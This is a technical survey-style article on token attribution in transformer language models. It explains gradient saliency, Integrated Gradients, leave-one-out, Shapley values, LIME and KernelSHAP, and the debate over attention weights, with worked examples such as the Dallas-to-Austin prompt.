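# Token attribution in transformer language models and how it compares with other explanations

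## What it means to explain a language model's output

Token attribution is a family of methods for explaining a language model's output. A language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of text to estimate what text comes next. It handles text in units called tokens, each a word or part of a word. Token attribution gives every input token a score for how much it contributed to a chosen output. The first such methods date from the 2010s and were used to explain image and text classifiers. Researchers have since adapted them to models that write whole answers, and have developed other explanations that start from the numbers inside the model.

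Language models need explaining because nobody writes the rules they follow. Developers design the training procedure but do not choose what the model learns from it, as Barez, Wu and colleagues point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internals of neural networks. Anyone who wants to know why a model gave a certain answer has to study the trained model.

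The correct way to complete the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" is with "Austin", because Dallas is in Texas and Austin is the capital of Texas. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly completed a version of this prompt with "Fact:" in front. *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity* (Lin, 2025) uses the prompt without "Fact:". The answer is easy to check, but it seems to require two facts, and the word that links them, "Texas", isn't in the prompt.

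### From the prompt to the next token

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer first splits the prompt into tokens. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracer*, an online tool for inspecting models, shows Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google DeepMind, splitting it into one token for each word, one for the colon after "Fact", and one marking the start of the text. Removing "Fact:" leaves nine tokens (the start marker and eight words). The model then replaces each token with its embedding, a list of numbers (a vector) that it learned for that token during training. The list is often thousands of entries long.

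The vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each position in the prompt has its own running vector, which researchers call the residual stream, and every layer adds something to it. Leaving out some rescaling steps, Barez and colleagues write layer $\ell$ as

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h_0$ holds the embeddings, Attn stands for attention and MLP for "multi-layer perceptron". The vector that the model computes at a given layer and position is an activation.

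Attention moves information between positions. Each layer has several attention heads that work in parallel. From the vector at every position, a head computes three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. To update position $t$, it compares the query there with the key at each position $t'$ that it has access to:

$$A_{t,t'} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_{t'}/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_s \exp(q_t \cdot k_s/\sqrt{d})},$$

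with $d$ the length of the query. These attention weights add up to one. The head averages the values using the weights, multiplies the result by a further matrix and adds it to the residual stream at $t$.

An MLP layer works on one position at a time. It multiplies the position's vector by a matrix that makes it much longer, applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry (a neuron), and multiplies the result by a second matrix to restore the original length. Broadly, attention moves information between positions and combines it, while MLP layers transform it and often retrieve facts. Many recent models change parts of this design, for example by choosing among several MLPs for each token, but their layers still add their outputs to the vector at each position.

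The prediction comes from the last position, the one that holds "is". Its vector began as the embedding of "is", which is the same whatever city the prompt names. Anything it contains about Dallas by the final layer must have arrived through attention, in one jump or several. The model multiplies this final vector by an output matrix and so gets a raw score, a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits $z$ into probabilities:

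$$p(\text{Austin}) = \frac{e^{z_{\text{Austin}}}}{\sum_v e^{z_v}}.$$

The software then picks a token, either the most probable one or a random draw weighted by the probabilities. To produce a longer answer, it appends that token to the input and runs the model again. The log-probability of a whole answer $y_1, \dots, y_m$ to a prompt $x$ is therefore the sum $\sum_i \log p(y_i \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})$.

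An explanation of a model's output needs a target, which is the number to be explained. The target could be the logit of "Austin", its probability, the log-probability of a full answer, or the gap between the logits of "Austin" and a rival such as "Houston". Adding the same amount to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so a token in the prompt can raise the logit of "Austin" without making "Austin" more likely. A token that raises the logits of city names in general might score high when the target is the logit of "Austin" and close to zero when the target is the gap between "Austin" and "Houston".

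The equations also show why input tokens are hard to score. The last vector equals the embedding plus everything that the attention and MLP layers have added. The terms in this sum correspond to layers rather than tokens, and each layer's term is a nonlinear function of vectors in which earlier attention steps have already mixed information from several tokens. Dividing the total among "Dallas", "state" and "capital" therefore requires a further rule, and researchers have proposed many.

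### Models that classify and models that write

Some transformers, such as BERT, which Google released in 2018, do not generate text. BERT is an encoder whose attention runs in both directions, so the vector for each word draws on the words before and after it. According to *Explainability for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2023), people typically took a medium-sized model of this kind, with up to about a billion adjustable numbers, added a small output layer, and trained it further on labelled examples of one task, such as telling positive from negative film reviews.

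GPT-3, Llama and Claude are decoder-only models, which generate text from left to right. Each position has access only to itself and to earlier positions. In the Dallas prompt, "Dallas" comes after "capital", so the vector at "capital" can't contain information about Dallas. The model can combine the two only at "Dallas" or "is".

A review classifier has a handful of possible labels and one obvious target for explanation, the score of the label it predicts. A chatbot's reply may run to hundreds of tokens, each with its own probability and its own input, which includes all the tokens generated before it. Many attribution methods were developed for classifiers, and the "Austin" example, a single token after a short prompt, is about as close as generated text comes to that case.

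### Four questions about one answer

Someone who asks why the model answered "Austin" could be asking any of several questions. Surveys divide the field differently, but four questions cover most of it.

Token attribution estimates how much each input token mattered to a model's output. In the notation of Zhao and colleagues, the input is $x_1, \dots, x_n$, the output is $f(x)$, and the method assigns each $x_i$ a relevance score $R(x_i)$. For the Dallas prompt, this gives nine scores, usually displayed as a heat map over the words. But "mattered" is ambiguous. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a mathematical survey, distinguishes dividing a single prediction among its inputs from measuring a causal effect, meaning how the prediction would change if someone intervened on the input. Most attribution methods compute contributions relative to a chosen reference, and according to the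 survey, these count as causal only under assumptions that researchers rarely state. Deleting "Dallas" and replacing it with "Los Angeles" are different experiments and may give different answers. No attribution formula can give "Texas" a score, because it is not among the nine input tokens.

An activation-based explanation describes what information the model's activations hold, including whether they represent Texas at all. An example is the claim that one can recover the name of the state from the vector at "Dallas" in some middle layer. Researchers often test such claims by training a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the property from the activations. But a vector can carry information that the model never uses for its answer. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath argue in *The Circuit Analysis Research Landscape* (2025), a joint post by researchers from five organisations, that explaining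 how a model does things requires describing the computations built on its representations as well as the representations themselves.

Lindsey and colleagues asked what steps the model takes to answer the Dallas prompt. The model might first work out that Dallas is in Texas and then that the capital of Texas is Austin, or it might have memorised the ending from a similar sentence in training. Both routes lead to the same word and could produce the same heat map, with "Dallas" and "capital" highlighted, so telling them apart requires a mechanistic explanation. This is an account of the model's internal steps that researchers test by intervening, for instance by suppressing an activation and observing how the output changes. The account is often a circuit, a subset of the model's components and connections that carries out one behaviour. The Dallas question has become a standard case, and in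 *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) call its circuit particularly well understood.

A user can also ask the model for its reasons. If the user types "Why?" after the answer "Austin", a chatbot may well reply that Dallas is in Texas and that Austin is the capital of Texas. The network generates this reply in further runs, after it has already produced "Austin". A model that had merely memorised the sentence could write the same reply, because its training text contains many explanations of this kind. There is also some support for the opposite view, that a model can, with the right elicitation, report things about its own computation that an outsider could not reliably work out from its behaviour. Barez and colleagues call this the "privileged access hypothesis" and count it among the field's core hypotheses, none of which anyone has yet rigorously proved.

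### One prompt or the whole model

Token scores explain one prediction on one input. Zhao and colleagues call this a local explanation, and they call an account of how the model works overall a global one. The nine scores for the Dallas prompt don't show what the model would rely on in a question about Mumbai.

Accounts of internal steps are often local as well. In their part of *The Circuit Analysis Research Landscape*, Michael Hanna, Owen Lewis and Emmanuel Ameisen compare one prominent type to "execution traces", which record a single run of a program. Such a trace can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but it does not directly show how the model adds numbers in general. Similarly, a trace of the Dallas prompt does not directly show how models store facts.

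One way to move from a local explanation towards a global one is to repeat the analysis over many related prompts. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) uses 100 prompts modelled on the Dallas one. Half link a city to a capital through a US state (Birmingham, Alabama, Montgomery), and half do so through another country (Mumbai, India, New Delhi). A pattern that recurred across all 100 would be decent evidence of a general procedure for capitals, but little evidence of one for factual recall as a whole.

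### Faithful and plausible explanations

A heat map can look convincing and still be wrong about the model. Suppose one highlights "capital", "state" and "Dallas" in the Dallas prompt. Most people would accept it because they would rely on those words themselves. But if the model answers "Austin" to almost any prompt that mentions Dallas, the heat map is wrong to highlight "capital", which has no effect on the answer.

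Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, gave the usual definitions of plausibility and faithfulness. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning process. Jacovi and Goldberg considered it dangerous to confuse the two. They gave the example of a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation of the prediction. If the judge believes the explanation gives the program's real reasons, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible outcome.

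Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that people cannot establish faithfulness by rating explanations, since raters who already understood the model would not need an explanation. Showing that users make better decisions with the explanation is not enough either. In their example, a system highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the better-looking heat maps and would do better at their task, even though every heat map misrepresented the model's reasoning. A related paper, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), goes further and treats the pursuit of plausibility in AI explanations as an ethical issue.

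Plausibility and faithfulness may still go together in practice. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) measured them separately for models' written explanations. GPT-4o rated plausibility on six aspects such as clarity, while the faithfulness score came from experiments on the models' activations. The two scores rose together, more clearly on one of the two datasets than on the other, but the paper advises caution because the sample was small. Even a well-established correlation would not show that any particular plausible explanation is faithful.

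Jacovi and Goldberg also doubted that perfect faithfulness is attainable. An explanation is simpler than the model, so it loses information and will not match what the model does on some inputs. Critics can therefore find a counterexample to any method, but a counterexample alone is little reason to reject it. They proposed judging faithfulness by degree, for a given model and task or for a given region of inputs. A method might be faithful enough for film reviews but not for question answering.

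### Three meanings of "attribution"

Two research communities use the word "attribution" for things other than scoring input tokens. Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) complained in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* that the term was overloaded. One community traces an output to the training documents that influenced the model to produce it, which the paper calls contributive attribution. The other looks for sources that support the output, as a footnote does, which the paper calls corroborative attribution.

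One scheme covers both citations and attribution to training data. A function $v(z, s)$ measures how good an attribution a source $s$, drawn from some collection, is for a stretch of output $z$. The attributions are all the pairs $(z, s)$ for which $v(z, s)$ reaches a chosen threshold. For citations, $v$ measures whether the source supports the statement, and for training data it measures the source's influence on the model.

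For the output "Austin", the three meanings of explanation give different results. Token attribution scores the words of the prompt. Training-data attribution returns documents from the training set, perhaps an old article about the Texas legislature. Worledge and colleagues note that these methods sometimes flag documents with no relevant content. Citation returns a page stating that Austin is the capital of Texas, which is a good citation even if the model never trained on it. The page shows that the answer is true but explains little about why the model gave it.

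The use of "attribution" has broadened further. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) groups "feature attribution", its name for scoring inputs, with data attribution and "component attribution", which scores parts of the model such as neurons. "Feature" is an awkward word here because people who study activations use it for a direction or unit inside the model that represents a recognisable concept. These categories also overlap when a chatbot answers from documents that a search tool has pasted into its prompt. Those documents are then part of the input, so scoring input tokens can help to show which passage the model relied on, whether or not it cites that passage.

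## General-purpose scoring methods, 2013 to 2017

Between 2013 and 2017, researchers devised the best-known formulas for scoring input tokens, mostly for image classifiers and models of tabular data. The formulas apply to almost any model that turns a list of numbers into a score $f(x)$. In a language model, the numbers are the entries of the tokens' embeddings, and $f$ is the chosen target, such as the logit of "Austin". Some methods use gradients, which measure how the score responds to tiny changes in these numbers. Others remove parts of the input and run the model again.

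### Gradients

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, started from a linear model of an image, $S(I) = w^\top I + b$, where the size of each weight shows how much its pixel matters. A deep network isn't linear, but a linear function approximates it near any particular image $I_0$. The weights of that function are the gradient of the class score:

$$w = \left.\frac{\partial S}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}.$$

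The saliency of a pixel is the absolute value of its entry in $w$. Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes gradients during training, finds all the entries in one backward pass, so the method needs very little compute.

For text, the gradient at each token is a vector with the same number of dimensions as the embedding, and the vector's length can serve as the token's score. This method is still in use. Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) applied it to Llama 3.2 in *Jacobian Scopes*, under the name Semantic Scope. In one of their examples, it traced the prediction that a person was a "liberal" to the word "Columbia", and the prediction "conservative" to "the South".

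Saliency has no sign, so it can't show whether a token raised the score or lowered it. It also ignores how much of each input is present. In *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017), Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues illustrated this with a model that predicts an investor's capital as $C = 1.05x_1 + 10x_2$. The gradients are 1.05 and 10, so the next dollar should go into the second investment. But an investor who put \$100,000 into the first and \$1,000 into the second ends up with \$115,000, and \$105,000 of that comes from the first.

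Gradient times input gives these contributions:

$$R_i = x_i \, \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}.$$

Gradient times input gives each input entry $x_i$ the score $R_i = x_i \, \partial f / \partial x_i$, where $f$ is the model's output. A token's score is the sum of $R_i$ over the entries of its embedding. *Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) described the method as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input were zero. Layer-wise relevance propagation, a 2015 method that passes the output score back through the network, reduces to the same formula in some simple networks.

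### Saturation and Integrated Gradients

Both gradient methods fail where the function is flat. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, gave a minimal example,

$$f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x), \qquad \mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z).$$

The function rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and stays there. At $x = 2$ the gradient is 0, so saliency and gradient times input both give $x$ a score of 0. Yet $x$ is the only input, and moving it from 0 to 2 raised the output from 0 to 1.

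Flat regions, or saturation, are common in classifiers. When a model is almost certain of a label, small changes to any one word barely move the probability. Choosing the logit as the target avoids this problem, but units inside the network can saturate too. Shrikumar and colleagues trained a network to recognise DNA sequences that contain two patterns, GATA and CAGATG. Gradient times input missed GATA, but their own method, DeepLIFT, found both. DeepLIFT compares each neuron's activation with its activation on a reference input and passes the differences back through the network. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017), which covers the later version of DeepLIFT, points out that a difference can be large where the gradient is zero.

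Sundararajan and colleagues kept the gradient but averaged it over a path. Integrated Gradients moves in a straight line from a baseline $x'$, an input that stands for "nothing there", to the actual input $x$:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i} \, d\alpha.$$

In the example, the path runs from 0 to 2. The gradient is 1 over the first half and 0 over the second, so its average is 0.5. Multiplying by the distance, 2, gives a score of 1, which is the whole change in the output.

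The software computes the gradient at evenly spaced points and adds up the results. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points were usually enough, though a translation model needed 100 to 1,000. As a check, the scores should add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, and if they don't, the user needs more points. Sundararajan and colleagues also tried the method on a model that predicts what type of answer a question calls for. It highlighted "how many" in questions that called for a number, which makes sense, but it also showed that the model treated the name "charles" as a sign of a yes/no question.

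### Removing one word at a time

A more direct approach is to take something away and see what changes. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) did this with images by covering one part at a time. For text, the method is called leave-one-out, and the score of word $i$ is

$$\phi_i = f(x) - f(x_{\text{without } i}).$$

Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, applied erasure to models that classify film reviews. They scored each word by the relative change in the log-likelihood of the correct label when they erased it. "Masterpiece" had the highest score in the best of their three models. Some words had negative scores, which means the model did better without them. One was "skip" in a favourable review that told readers to "skip work to see it at the first opportunity".

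Leave-one-out needs one extra run of the model per word, and it handles redundancy badly. If a review calls a film both "superb" and "brilliant", and either word is enough for a confident positive label, removing one changes almost nothing, so both score close to zero. Li and colleagues also searched for the smallest set of words whose removal changes the label, which avoids this problem.

Words can also change each other's effect. Suppose a sentiment model gives these scores:

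| Words present | Sentiment score |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| "not" | −0.2 |
| "good" | 2 |
| "not good" | −1 |

Removing "not" from "not good" leaves "good", so leave-one-out gives "not" a score of $-1 - 2 = -3$. Removing "good" leaves "not", so "good" scores $-1 - (-0.2) = -0.8$. The negative score for "good" is correct in the sense that the text would be less negative without it. But the two scores add up to −3.8, while the whole text scores only −1.

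### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a way to divide a group's winnings among its members. Applied to text, the method starts with no words, adds them one at a time, and records how much each one changes the model's score. The result depends on the order, so a word's Shapley value is its average effect over all possible orders. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) defines Shapley values this way.

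"Not good" has only two orders:

| Order of adding | Effect of "not" | Effect of "good" |
|---|---|---|
| "not", then "good" | −0.2 | −0.8 |
| "good", then "not" | −3 | 2 |
| Average | −1.6 | 0.6 |

The Shapley values are −1.6 for "not" and +0.6 for "good", which add up to −1, the score of the full text. "Good" has a positive Shapley value but a negative leave-one-out score. Both calculations are correct, but they measure different things. Leave-one-out measures how the score changes when the word is deleted from the full text. A Shapley value is the word's fair share of the total score, taking into account that the word raises the score in some contexts and lowers it in others.

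The disagreement comes entirely from the interaction between the words. Their separate scores, −0.2 and 2, add up to 1.8, but together they score −1, so the interaction contributes −2.8. Leave-one-out includes the full −2.8 in each word's score, which counts it twice and makes the total too low by 2.8. Shapley values include half of it in each word's score.

Deng, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Attribution Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, write both methods, and several others, as one formula:

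$$a_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} w_S \, \big[ F(S \cup \{i\}) - F(S) \big].$$

Here $N$ is the set of all words, and $F(S)$ is the model's score when only the words in $S$ are present. The methods differ in the weights $w_S$. Leave-one-out puts all the weight on the set of all words except the one being scored. Shapley values use $w_S = |S|!\,(n - |S| - 1)!/n!$ for a text of $n$ words.

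Whatever the weights, one score per word cannot predict the effect of every removal when words interact. Ancona and colleagues asked when the scores of a set of inputs add up to the effect of removing the whole set. For the methods they studied, which included leave-one-out and Integrated Gradients, this held for sets of every size only if the model behaved linearly. In "Not good", the scores must be −3 and −0.8 to predict the single deletions, but they must add up to −1 to predict the deletion of both words. Capturing the interaction requires a separate score. In Ancona and colleagues' paper, a very shallow network for film reviews behaved almost linearly, with each word contributing much the same in any context, and all the methods gave equivalent results.

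Computing exact Shapley values requires running the model on every subset of the words in a text. A text of $n$ words has $2^n$ subsets, so 20 words require more than a million runs. All practical versions, including those researchers later developed for prompts, therefore rely on sampling or another shortcut.

### LIME and KernelSHAP

LIME, which stands for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, fits a simple model to the behaviour of a complicated one near a single input. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, wanted a method that would work on any classifier, including those without usable gradients. For text, it has four steps:

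1. Represent the text as a list of ones, one for each distinct word.
2. Make many altered copies by switching randomly chosen words to zero, and run the model on each.
3. Weight each copy by its similarity to the original, $\pi_x(z) = \exp(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2)$, where $D$ is a distance and $\sigma$ sets how fast the weight falls.
4. Choose at most $K$ words and fit a linear model $g$ that minimises $\sum \pi_x(z)\,(f(z) - g(z'))^2$, where $z'$ is the list of ones and zeros for copy $z$.

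The coefficients of $g$ are the scores. The limit of $K$ words keeps the explanation short enough to read.

Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME on a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out data. The explanation for one message highlighted "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The classifier had learned a quirk of the dataset that could not be detected from its accuracy.

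LIME's scores depend on settings that have no firm justification. If a linear model fits all four versions of "not good" with equal weight, "not" gets −1.6 and "good" gets 0.6, with a constant of 0.7. These scores are the Shapley values, but the fitted model predicts −0.3 for the full text, where the real score is −1. If $\sigma$ is so small that the empty text hardly counts, the scores approach −3 and −0.8, the leave-one-out values. Changing $\sigma$ can therefore change the sign of the score for "good". Ribeiro and colleagues also acknowledged a more basic limit, which is that if the model is highly nonlinear even close to the input, there may be no faithful linear explanation. They suggested measuring how well $g$ fits and showing the result to the user.

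Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, worked out which settings make LIME's regression produce Shapley values. Their method, KernelSHAP, drops the limit on the number of words and weights a copy that keeps $k$ of the $M$ words by

$$\pi = \frac{M - 1}{\binom{M}{k} \, k \, (M - k)}.$$

The empty text and the full text have infinite weight, so the linear model must match both exactly. For "not good", this fixes the constant at 0 and the sum of the scores at −1. The two single-word texts have equal weight, and the best fit misses each by 1.4, giving scores of −1.6 for "not" and 0.6 for "good". For longer texts, KernelSHAP fits a sample of the possible copies, and Lundberg and Lee found that this needed fewer runs than estimating each Shapley value separately.

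They also proved that Shapley values are the only additive scores with all three of the following properties. The scores add up to the model's output (local accuracy), an absent input scores zero (missingness), and an input's score doesn't fall if the model changes so that the input contributes at least as much as before in every context (consistency). LIME's usual settings violate local accuracy, consistency, or both.

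The theorem does not specify the model's score when a word is absent. SHAP, Lundberg and Lee's general framework, uses the expected output given the words that are present. Since this is hard to compute, KernelSHAP usually assumes that inputs are independent and fills in absent words without regard to those present. Words are far from independent, and filling the gap after "Los" with a random word will rarely produce "Angeles". *Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes that the two ways of filling gaps agree only when inputs are independent and otherwise give different Shapley values.

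### The axioms

Sundararajan and colleagues doubted that experiments could settle which method is best. If a score drops after someone removes the highlighted pixels, the pixels may have mattered, or the network may simply never have seen such a damaged image. They proposed judging methods by axioms, properties that any reasonable method should have. Five come up most often:

- **Completeness:** the scores add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, the difference between the output on the input and on the baseline.
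- **Sensitivity:** if the input differs from the baseline in one place and the output differs too, that place gets a non-zero score.
- **Implementation invariance:** two networks that compute the same function get the same scores, however they are built.
- **Symmetry:** if swapping two inputs never changes the output, and they have equal values in both the input and the baseline, they get equal scores.
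- **Dummy:** an input that the function ignores scores zero.

| Method | Completeness | Sensitivity | Implementation invariance | Symmetry | Dummy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Gradient times input | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Leave-one-out | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| LIME | no | not guaranteed | yes | not guaranteed | not guaranteed |
| Exact Shapley values, fixed baseline | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
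| Integrated Gradients | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

LIME's gaps come from its random copies, its weights and its word limit. The limit might, for example, keep only one of two equally important words. The entry for Shapley values assumes a fixed baseline. If SHAP's conditional expectation is used instead, a word that doesn't affect the model's output can get a non-zero score, because its presence changes which other words are likely.

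DeepLIFT satisfies sensitivity but not implementation invariance. It multiplies ratios of differences from layer to layer, and the chain rule holds for gradients but not for these ratios, so two networks that compute the same function can get different scores. Ancona and colleagues showed that DeepLIFT can also lose completeness when a network multiplies activations together. Attention does this when it multiplies values by attention weights.

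Integrated Gradients and Shapley values both satisfy every axiom in the table, so these axioms can't decide between them. Sundararajan and colleagues proved that Integrated Gradients is the only symmetric method that follows a single path, but Shapley values average over many paths. For $f = \min(x_1, x_2)$, the output rises from 0 at a baseline of $(0, 0)$ to 1 at an input of $(1, 3)$. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$ because it is the smaller number all along the path. Shapley values give each input ½ because the output stays at 0 until both are present. Sundararajan and colleagues called it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one result. The axioms also don't determine the baseline, since Integrated Gradients satisfies all five whichever baseline the user picks.

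### What is awkward about text

Text has no equivalent of the black image, which is a natural baseline for pictures because it is a valid input that people readily see as empty. Deleting "film" from "The film was not good" leaves "The was not good", and the output of a model that has only seen grammatical reviews may change because of the broken sentence as well as the missing word. The problem is worse with LIME and KernelSHAP because many of their altered copies of the input lack most of the words.

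Gradient methods can replace a word's embedding instead of deleting the word. Sundararajan and colleagues used a vector of zeros. They conceded that it doesn't correspond to any valid text, but argued that training tends to give unimportant words short vectors, so a zero vector can reasonably represent a word of no importance. Other researchers use the embedding of the padding token, which is added to short texts to make all inputs the same length. The choice matters because Integrated Gradients multiplies by $x_i - x'_i$, the difference between the input and the baseline, so a word whose embedding lies near the baseline will get a low score even if the model depends on it.

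The straight path is also a problem because it passes through points that don't correspond to words. There is usually no word halfway between the embedding of "good" and a vector of zeros, for example, so gradients are computed at points the model wasn't trained on. Sanyal and Ren (2021), in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, replaced the straight line with a path that stays close to real words. Starting from the input word, their algorithm picks an "anchor" word from its nearest neighbours, adjusts the anchor's vector so that every entry lies between those of the word and the baseline, and repeats the search from the anchor. On one film-review model, this cut the average distance from the path to the nearest real word from 0.344 to 0.229. The method beat Integrated Gradients and three other gradient methods in eight of nine combinations of model and dataset.

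Enguehard (2023), in *Sequential Integrated Gradients*, suspected a different cause. Integrated Gradients moves all the words towards the baseline at once, so the sentence can lose or change its meaning on the way. Sequential Integrated Gradients moves one word at a time and keeps the others fixed. Enguehard also replaced the padding token with the mask token as the baseline, because the padding embedding is untrained and could lie close to some word by accident. Training for BERT and similar models uses the mask token to hide the words they must predict.

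With the mask token, the ranking of the older methods reversed. The figures below are for BERT on SST2, a set of film-review sentences. They show how far the probability of the predicted label fell when the top-scoring 20% of words were removed, so higher is better.

| Method | Padding baseline (Sanyal and Ren) | Mask baseline (Enguehard) |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.237 | 0.345 |
| Discretized Integrated Gradients | 0.292 | 0.287 |
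| Sequential Integrated Gradients | – | 0.392 |

The columns come from separate experiments, so scores can be reliably compared only within a column. Enguehard concluded that keeping the path close to real words may matter less than Sanyal and Ren thought. But the test hides words, which may favour a method that uses the mask token as its baseline.

Sequential Integrated Gradients is close to a much older method, leave-one-out, but with a mask in place of a deletion. By Enguehard's formula, a word's total score before rescaling equals the change in output when the mask token replaces that word. One extra run per word would therefore give the same ranking without gradients. As a result, the scores also no longer add up to the difference in output between the full text and a fully masked one. The gradient version is slow, taking about five days to process 2,000 longer film reviews on a single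 graphics processor.

Work on both paths and baselines has continued. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (Sinha Roy and Kundu, 2024) proposed another curved path close to real words and reported better results than existing methods on almost all its measures. *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) averages scores over many baselines along the straight line, which gives more weight to gradients near the actual input. Its scores add up to the difference between the model's output for that input and its average output over those baselines.

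The mask token doesn't work as a baseline for most chatbots, because models that generate text from left to right aren't trained with one. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) uses it as the baseline for a model that was trained with masks, and notes that left-to-right models never learned to treat zeros or padding as missing information.

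## From attention weights to full decomposition, 2019 to 2025

Attention weights look like token scores, and plotting them takes no gradients or extra runs because the model already computes them. Many researchers therefore treated them as a record of what a model had used. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) quoted one claim that attention provides "an important way to explain the workings of neural models". They knew of no formal test of this idea, so they ran one.

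### The dispute over attention weights

The early experiments mostly used recurrent networks, which read a text word by word and carry information forward. A BiLSTM, a recurrent network that reads in both directions, turns each word into a vector $h_t$. A single attention layer gives each vector a weight $\alpha_t$, and the classifier bases its prediction on the weighted average $\sum_t \alpha_t h_t$. Because there is only one set of weights, researchers don't have to choose which layer or head to plot.

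Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention weights explain predictions, they should agree with other measures of importance, and different weights should lead to different predictions. They tested both expectations on text classification, question answering, and deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

Jain and Wallace measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings match and about 0 when they are unrelated. On a set of film-review sentences, the BiLSTM's attention weights had an average τ of about 0.4 with gradients and 0.3 with leave-one-out. A τ of 0.4 means that two rankings without ties put 70% of word pairs in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. When the task was to tell hockey messages from baseball messages, τ with gradients was only about 0.1. Gradients and leave-one-out generally agreed with each other much better than either did with attention.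 Jain and Wallace also tried a simpler network that processes each word separately before the attention layer. Its attention weights agreed far better with gradients, with τ between 0.65 and 0.81 on the classification tasks.

That contrast may arise because a BiLSTM's vector for one word also holds information about other words. A high weight at the position of "film" may therefore have little to do with "film". A heat map drawn over the original words does not show this.

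For the second test, Jain and Wallace kept the vectors $h_t$ fixed and changed only the weights. They shuffled the weights 100 times per text, then searched for the weights that differed most from the originals while moving the output by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). In one negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the alternative ones highlighted "was", yet the model's output was 0.01 in both cases. Shuffling the weights of that review changed the output by a median of 0.006. On most datasets, it was easy to find very different weights that barely changed the output. An exception was detecting diabetes from hospital discharge summaries. When the model predicted diabetes, changing the weights changed the output, probably because a few words reveal the diagnosis.

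Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested the weaker claim that the weights correctly rank the attention layer's own inputs by importance, regardless of what information those inputs already carry from other words. They set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the rest to add up to one, and reran the final classification layer. The data were questions sorted by topic and reviews sorted by star rating, with five or ten classes.

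Removing the highest attention weight nearly always changed the output more than removing a random one, which is evidence that attention weights indicate importance. But the change was usually small. In models that attend over sentences, neither removal changed the predicted class for 84% to 90% of documents, even though most documents had ten sentences or fewer.

Serrano and Smith then removed items in ranked order, starting from the top, until the predicted class changed. A good ranking should need few removals. They compared the attention ranking with one based on the gradient of the decision with respect to each attention weight. In every model whose encoder mixed information between words, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals on at least 1.6 times as many texts as the attention ranking did. Recurrent models often kept their prediction until most of the items were gone. Models that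 mixed only neighbouring words changed their prediction sooner, and models with no mixing sooner still. In the models with no mixing, attention ranked items about as well as gradients did, or better. The results of both papers suggest that mixing before the attention layer is a large part of why attention rankings can be unreliable.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but objected to the search for alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had changed the weights directly, separately for each text. A trained attention layer computes its weights from the text, but nobody had shown that any single model would produce the alternatives. The search could also adjust many weights to match a single output number, since the average film review in the data had 179 tokens. Even if a second explanation exists, the first may still be valid.

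They ran four tests, again on BiLSTM classifiers. In the first, they trained models whose attention weights were all equal. On two news datasets, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, barely changed (0.964 against 0.960 on one of them). They concluded that these datasets could not show whether attention explains a model's predictions, because "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". On the diabetes task, equal weights lowered F1 from 0.775 to 0.706, so learned attention weights helped there.

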